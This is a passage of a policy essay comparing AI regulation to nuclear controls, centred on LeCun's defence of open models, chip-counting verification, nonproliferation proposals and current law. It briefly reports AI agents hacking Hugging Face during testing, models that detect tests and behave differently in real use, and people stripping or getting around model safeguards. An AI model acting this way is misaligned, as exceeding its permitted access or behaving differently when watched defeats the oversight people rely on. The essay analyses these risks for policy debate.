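LeCun also doubted that terrorists could do much with open models. According to Business Insider, he told *Wired* in December 2023 that they "would need access to 2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", along with enough money and talent. GPUs are the chips companies use to train and run AI. He added that even China lacked what it needed because of the American embargo on advanced chips.

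LeCun's figure is a reasonable estimate of what someone needs to train a model from scratch, since Meta used about 2,000 GPUs to train the largest version of the first Llama. But someone who downloads Llama 2 needs only two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run it at full precision, and can manage with less by rounding the weights. LeCun may have meant that a plot to take over the world would need many copies running at once, in which case his figure could be too low. But most of the harms Hinton describes are smaller than a world takeover. In the British government's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest successful attack used about $50 of computing. The testers had to switch off Astra's safeguards because it is a closed model, but attackers could remove the safeguards from an equally capable open model themselves.

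### Who controls what people know

LeCun's best argument for open models is that closed AI would put a few companies in charge of what people learn about the world. This argument does not depend on open models being harmless. He repeated it in his keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*. LeCun said that AI would soon mediate "all of our interaction with the digital world", and that control by so few companies would be very dangerous for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed that their countries needed open models if they were to be more than consumers of AI.

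LeCun proposed a practical alternative called Project Tapestry. Each partner, such as a country or a university, would train on its own cultural material and share only its updates to the weights, not the data. The partners would combine these updates into one global model. LeCun thinks this model could surpass closed models. If it did, countries that cannot afford to train a leading model alone would have a share in one. The project would also weaken the barrier that Hinton relies on, the high cost of training, if the partners shared that cost and then published the result.

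In the same keynote, according to Belshaw's transcript, LeCun returned to the printing press and spoke of "medieval obscurantism". In Cannes, he had already cited the Ottoman ban on printing. But Jewish, Armenian and Greek printers worked in the Ottoman Empire long before the first official press for Turkish books opened in the 1720s, and historians disagree about whether any sultan banned printing in general. Unlike the nuclear comparison, the printing comparison correctly implies that copying costs little and most copies do good. But a reader has to carry out a book's instructions, whereas an AI agent can do some of the work itself.

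In an interview at a 2025 conference, Zhao asked Hinton whether control of AI by a handful of companies would create a technological dictatorship (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Hinton put more of the blame on the political system in which the companies operate, though he also said that a government that controls AI can very easily suppress dissent. His point about causes is fair, but it leaves open what a country without its own AI should do.

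AI differs from nuclear weapons in what a country loses by not controlling it, and this difference matters more than what AI's designers intend. Most countries lose little in daily life by not having a bomb, but if LeCun is right about how people will use AI, a country with no say over it would lose a great deal. Restricting weights would therefore do harm that restricting plutonium doesn't, and a ban could be a mistake even if open models were fairly dangerous.

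It is less clear whether LeCun thinks any model is too dangerous to release. He told the Senate, "This doesn't mean that every model can or should be open." But TMTPost reported that when AsianFin asked him about AI powerful enough to affect humanity, he said he would still insist on open source. The two statements may be consistent, since a company may have commercial reasons to keep a model closed, and LeCun was speaking for Meta in the Senate. He also expects developers not to build AI that they cannot make safe. If they don't, nobody will have to decide whether to publish it. But this relies on developers recognising the danger before they publish, and he did not tell the senators how they would do that or which models should stay closed.

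### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

LeCun is surely right that well-meaning people outnumber attackers. How much this helps depends on the kind of attack. Suppose N people can use a dangerous model without safeguards, a share p of them will try to cause a disaster, and a share s of those attempts get past the defences. The expected number of disasters is then

N × p × s.

If one person in a million would try an attack, the expected number of attempts is 0.001 when 1,000 people have the model and 10 when 10 million have it. Releasing the model multiplies the expected attempts by 10,000, so it reduces the number of disasters only if it also helps defenders cut s by a factor of more than 10,000. These numbers are invented, and a few of the 10 million might have found another way to attack anyway. But the example shows that the 9,999,990 good users reduce the risk only if they do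 something that lowers s.

In computer security, defenders with AI can often stop attackers who have it too. Anyone who finds a flaw can report it, and a single correction then protects everybody who installs it. When more people have good AI, more people can look for flaws, and a program has a limited number of them. Defenders can also use the model to check their own software before they publish it, when attackers have not seen it yet. This is the most favourable case for LeCun, but even here the advantage depends on speed. Buntz reports that Hinton, speaking in Las Vegas, described research at the University of Toronto on a cheap computer worm that uses a language model. An ordinary worm looks for the same flaw on every machine, but this one looks for new flaws as it spreads, so correcting one flaw would not stop it.

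Pathogens are harder to defend against. AI could help scientists design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The British government authorised the first Covid vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but by then about 1.5 million people had died, by official counts. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would protect people against many diseases at once, but governments have to pay for them in advance. Giving more people a model does not much speed up vaccine testing, manufacturing and uptake, or these preparations.

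There is almost no defence against a nuclear explosion. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", in which physicists had discovered a way to release nuclear energy with very simple equipment, such as an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then destroy a city, and it would not help that everyone else had the same device. Bostrom argues that civilisation would probably not survive this without drastic measures, because in a large population a few people will always want to cause destruction, whether from hatred, ideology or madness.

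The thought experiment shows that good people having more nuclear weapons is not why the world has survived them. Deterrence has probably helped with governments, but it does not work on someone who is willing to die. Cities have been protected from individuals because the uranium and plutonium for a bomb are hard to make. Hinton's joke about the good guys' bigger bombs depends on the same point. Bostrom was describing an imaginary technology, though, and nothing suggests that any open model released so far comes close to it. To win the argument, LeCun's critics need to show that some future model would be more like easy nukes than like a tool for finding software flaws.

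### The gap between open and closed models

LeCun's belief that good people will have the more powerful AI also depends on how far the best models are ahead of the ones anyone can download, and that gap is small. CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes open models catching up with closed ones "in only a few months". In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that rivalled the leading closed ones at tasks that agents carry out on their own. GLM-5.2 is also evidence against LeCun's remark that the chip embargo had left China without the necessary resources.

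In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open models, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Four days later, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) listed OpenAI among the companies behind the letter, so OpenAI may have joined late. In Las Vegas, Ng accused the leading laboratories of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". He may be right about some of their motives, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because people who run open models need chips. Neither the companies' support for open models nor the motives on either side show whether the models are dangerous.

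Permanent secrecy looks unrealistic if open models are only a few months behind, since another company will probably publish something similar before long. But a laboratory that finds its new model is very good at breaking into networks can use those months to give software companies early access, so they can fix the worst flaws before an open model catches up. A few months would not be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

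This head start most closely resembles the advantage LeCun promised the good people in 2023, but it exists because the leading companies do not publish their best models. If they did, defenders would still have more money and chips, but attackers would get the same model on the same day.

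## Whether AI research should be controlled like nuclear technology

LeCun wants governments to regulate AI products and leave research and development alone. This policy doesn't depend on what AI is for, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still accept it. LeCun explained it to Andrew Ng in April 2023, when they discussed a proposed six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make AI safer. He accepted product rules like those for drugs, cars and aeroplanes, and said he would stop a product if a small trial revealed real harm.

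His main reason is that it is too early to control AI research this way, which was also the point of his turbojet comparison. In October 2023, he told the *Financial Times* that no AI system could yet learn as well as a cat, and he accused supporters of early rules of seeking regulatory capture, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. In a May 2024 post on X, he moved the jet comparison back to 1925, writing that worrying about how to control superhuman AI was like worrying in that year about airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

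LeCun has compared regulating leading AI models now to regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. The year weakens his comparison, because the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, under which the government licensed pilots, inspected aircraft and investigated accidents. Regulators had years of experience before the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and decades before the first jet airliner carried passengers in 1952. LeCun could reply that the Act covered aircraft people were already flying and left research free. That is a fair defence of his distinction between regulating products and regulating research, but the regulators still started work without needing to know what a jet would look like.

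The distinction between research and products is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. LeCun told Ng that GPT-4 was product development, since OpenAI no longer revealed how its products worked. On that view, the proposed pause would hardly have affected research. Open models are a more difficult case, because LeCun regards them as infrastructure for others to customise. If only the customised version counts as a product, regulators have to find everyone who has fine-tuned a copy. Ng noted, as reassurance, that governments can make companies shut down their servers, but that doesn't affect copies on other people's computers.

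Research can also do harm before it leads to a product. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Drugs, one of LeCun's own examples, are regulated during research too. An American company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people.

### How nuclear controls work

Governments don't wait for a finished weapon before they apply nuclear controls, which fall mainly on the material.

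Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. In return for these promises and access to peaceful nuclear technology, the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. India has always refused to join the treaty, which it calls discriminatory. LeCun's complaint about incumbents applies here too, because the treaty lets the first countries to get nuclear weapons keep them while barring other members from having any.

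Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520. If inspectors measure 519, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. This is difficult at large plants, because one that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1 per cent measurement error could be out by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and they wipe surfaces for traces of material that the operator hasn't declared.

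Export limits make it harder to build a secret plant. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of equipment such as centrifuge parts.

Nuclear controls have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

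### The specialists' objections

Some nuclear-policy specialists rejected the IAEA as a model for AI within weeks of OpenAI's proposal, without using LeCun's argument about purpose. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which leave measurable traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, so they thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open models spread. They preferred regulation like the FDA's, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, and an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel to collect evidence.

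Afina and Lewis also saw no hard evidence at the time that AI threatened human existence. Their technical objection doesn't rely on this, however, and a danger that inspectors can't find is a reason to worry more.

Stewart (2023) raised a political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article argues that governments agreed to nuclear controls because they agreed about the threat, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. The second claim is more open to dispute after the incidents of 2026, but governments still do not agree about the threat. President Trump calls warnings about AI's dangers a "hoax", according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report published by Japan Today in October 2026.

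A June 2023 commentary from the Hudson Institute also rejected the IAEA model, arguing that if the alarm about AI is justified and governments respond with something like the IAEA, "we're already doomed." People can therefore reject the model either because they think AI is harmless or because they think it is too dangerous for inspections to handle.

### Counting chips

The best answer to Afina and Lewis is that inspectors could count the hardware. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) compares AI's supply chain to the traceable industrial process behind nuclear weapons. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United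 Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images.

| | Uranium and plutonium for weapons | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A few countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Almost entirely TSMC |
| What gives it away | Radiation and microscopic traces | Power use and very large buildings |
| How much is enough | Physics sets a fairly constant amount | Less each year, as training methods improve |
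| What inspectors can learn | Whether any is missing, and how far someone has enriched it | Where the chips are, but not easily what they compute |

The most serious difference from nuclear technology is the amount of hardware needed. Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of that year, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Reaching the threshold in 90 days would therefore take about 32,000 chips and roughly 45 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide.

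But Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, the same result would take about 5,400 chips after one year, 900 after two and 150 after three. Inspectors would have little chance of finding 150 chips by satellite. Miotti concedes that the resources needed to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could become too small to monitor within a few years, and treats this as a reason to hurry.

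Thresholds based on computing power are already outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. LeCun rejected such thresholds in 2023, and Kaplan's account is good evidence for his view. Kaplan also wrote that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so counting chips could still show who can compete at the frontier, even if it doesn't show which model is dangerous.

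### Proposals for nonproliferation and a ban

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the most detailed plan for treating chips like nuclear material. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer a few months later, while LeCun still worked there. They want governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling, as governments try to do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Companies would also protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards. The purpose is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists while letting most research continue.

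They propose using deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but identifies several weaknesses. Deterrence would probably slow progress without stopping it permanently, and it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

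Miotti wants to go further and ban superintelligence everywhere. Countries would verify each other's compliance and use sanctions, export controls or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared the essay on X, and LeCun replied with the jet-engine comparison. That reply works better against someone who wants detailed safety rules for superintelligence than against Miotti, who thinks nobody should build it because no technical solution is in sight. To answer Miotti, LeCun has to show that developers will learn to control such systems before they finish one.

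Miotti's ban also differs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and promises the rest the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Scher (2025) goes further in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposing an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research itself, the kind of control LeCun opposes. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

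*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as precedents for verification. The biological precedent is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, partly because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. AI research resembles biology more than uranium enrichment in this respect, at least once it needs only a modest number of chips.

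### Running laboratories like nuclear plants

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous models, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and called for AI laboratories to operate like nuclear power plants. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that they should plan slowly and carefully and have several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his remark that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems.

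Robinson's proposal concerns accidents, so it doesn't require anyone to keep AI from other countries, and it doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb. LeCun might well agree with much of it, since he blamed the same incidents on badly designed sandboxes.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers fails once in 100 emergencies, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But at Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. AI has a similar weakness. Japan Today reports that Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. A model that recognises tests could pass several of them for that same reason, so the extra tests would add little protection.

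If governments made such precautions compulsory, the disagreement with LeCun would return. In the United States, even a university needs a licence to run a small research reactor. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to laboratories before they had a product, and LeCun opposes regulation at that stage. But the danger Robinson describes arises in the laboratory, so a rule that applied only from release would not cover it.

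### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They say nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce as capable models become cheaper to build. It would also leave a few companies in control, and if one of their models leaked, everyone else would be unprepared.

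They would rather make society more resilient by strengthening it at the points where attacks do damage. For example, email providers can filter phishing messages, whether or not an AI wrote them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse orders for dangerous sequences. The second measure is quite close to nuclear controls because it restricts a physical material an attacker needs, but it doesn't restrict the AI model.

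In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan have since called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They now describe AI as transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still expect its effects to come at the pace of human and organisational change.

Their argument seems right about ordinary cyberattacks and fraud, where restrictions would greatly harm legitimate users and attackers have other tools. It is less convincing for threats that defenders can't prepare for in time. Governments can pursue both restriction and resilience, though, because closed models give defenders a head start that they can use to prepare.

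### Whether the rules can wait

LeCun's timing argument depends on how much warning people will get. Waiting for a working design for human-level AI before regulating is safe only if governments can then write rules, hire inspectors and begin enforcement before anyone can use the design to do serious harm.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine companies that make general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. Nuclear controls took longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the United States used two atomic bombs in 1945, and by then five countries had the weapon.

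In 2023 LeCun told Ng that machines would match human intelligence "in the next few decades", which would leave plenty of time. Recent estimates are much shorter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the same month, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

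These estimates may not apply to everything humans do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and its results on open-ended ones, and LeCun expects human-level AI to need an entirely different design. But even if the forecast is wrong by three years, a law that takes five years to pass would come too late. The most immediate dangers also don't depend on human-level AI, since a model that breaks into company networks can be much worse than a person at other things.

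Physicists once restricted research before anyone had a working design. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The restriction was possible because the physicists were few, knew each other and feared the same enemy. Today's AI researchers are far more numerous and work for competing companies.

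LeCun is right that early rules can target the wrong thing, as the 10²⁶ threshold did. This is a stronger argument against bans and rigid technical standards than against reporting requirements. Requiring companies to report serious incidents and describe their safety tests does little harm if it starts too early, and regulators will know more when they have to decide on stricter rules.

### What the law requires of open models

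Current law mostly follows this lighter approach. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, much as LeCun would like. The Act has imposed duties on publishers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but those who use a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data.

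The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models, open or closed, must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to protect the weights of these models from theft, but only until they publish them.

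No US federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. In 2024, after a study that Biden had ordered the year before, the Commerce Department concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open models and recommended monitoring them. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to open and closed models.

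American export controls come closer to nuclear nonproliferation. The government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, unless those weights were published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

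In June 2026 the Trump administration briefly went further when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

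Like nonproliferation rules, the order limited access by nationality, but it worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights. American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore faces fewer export restrictions than one that keeps them closed, the reverse of how governments treat enriched uranium.
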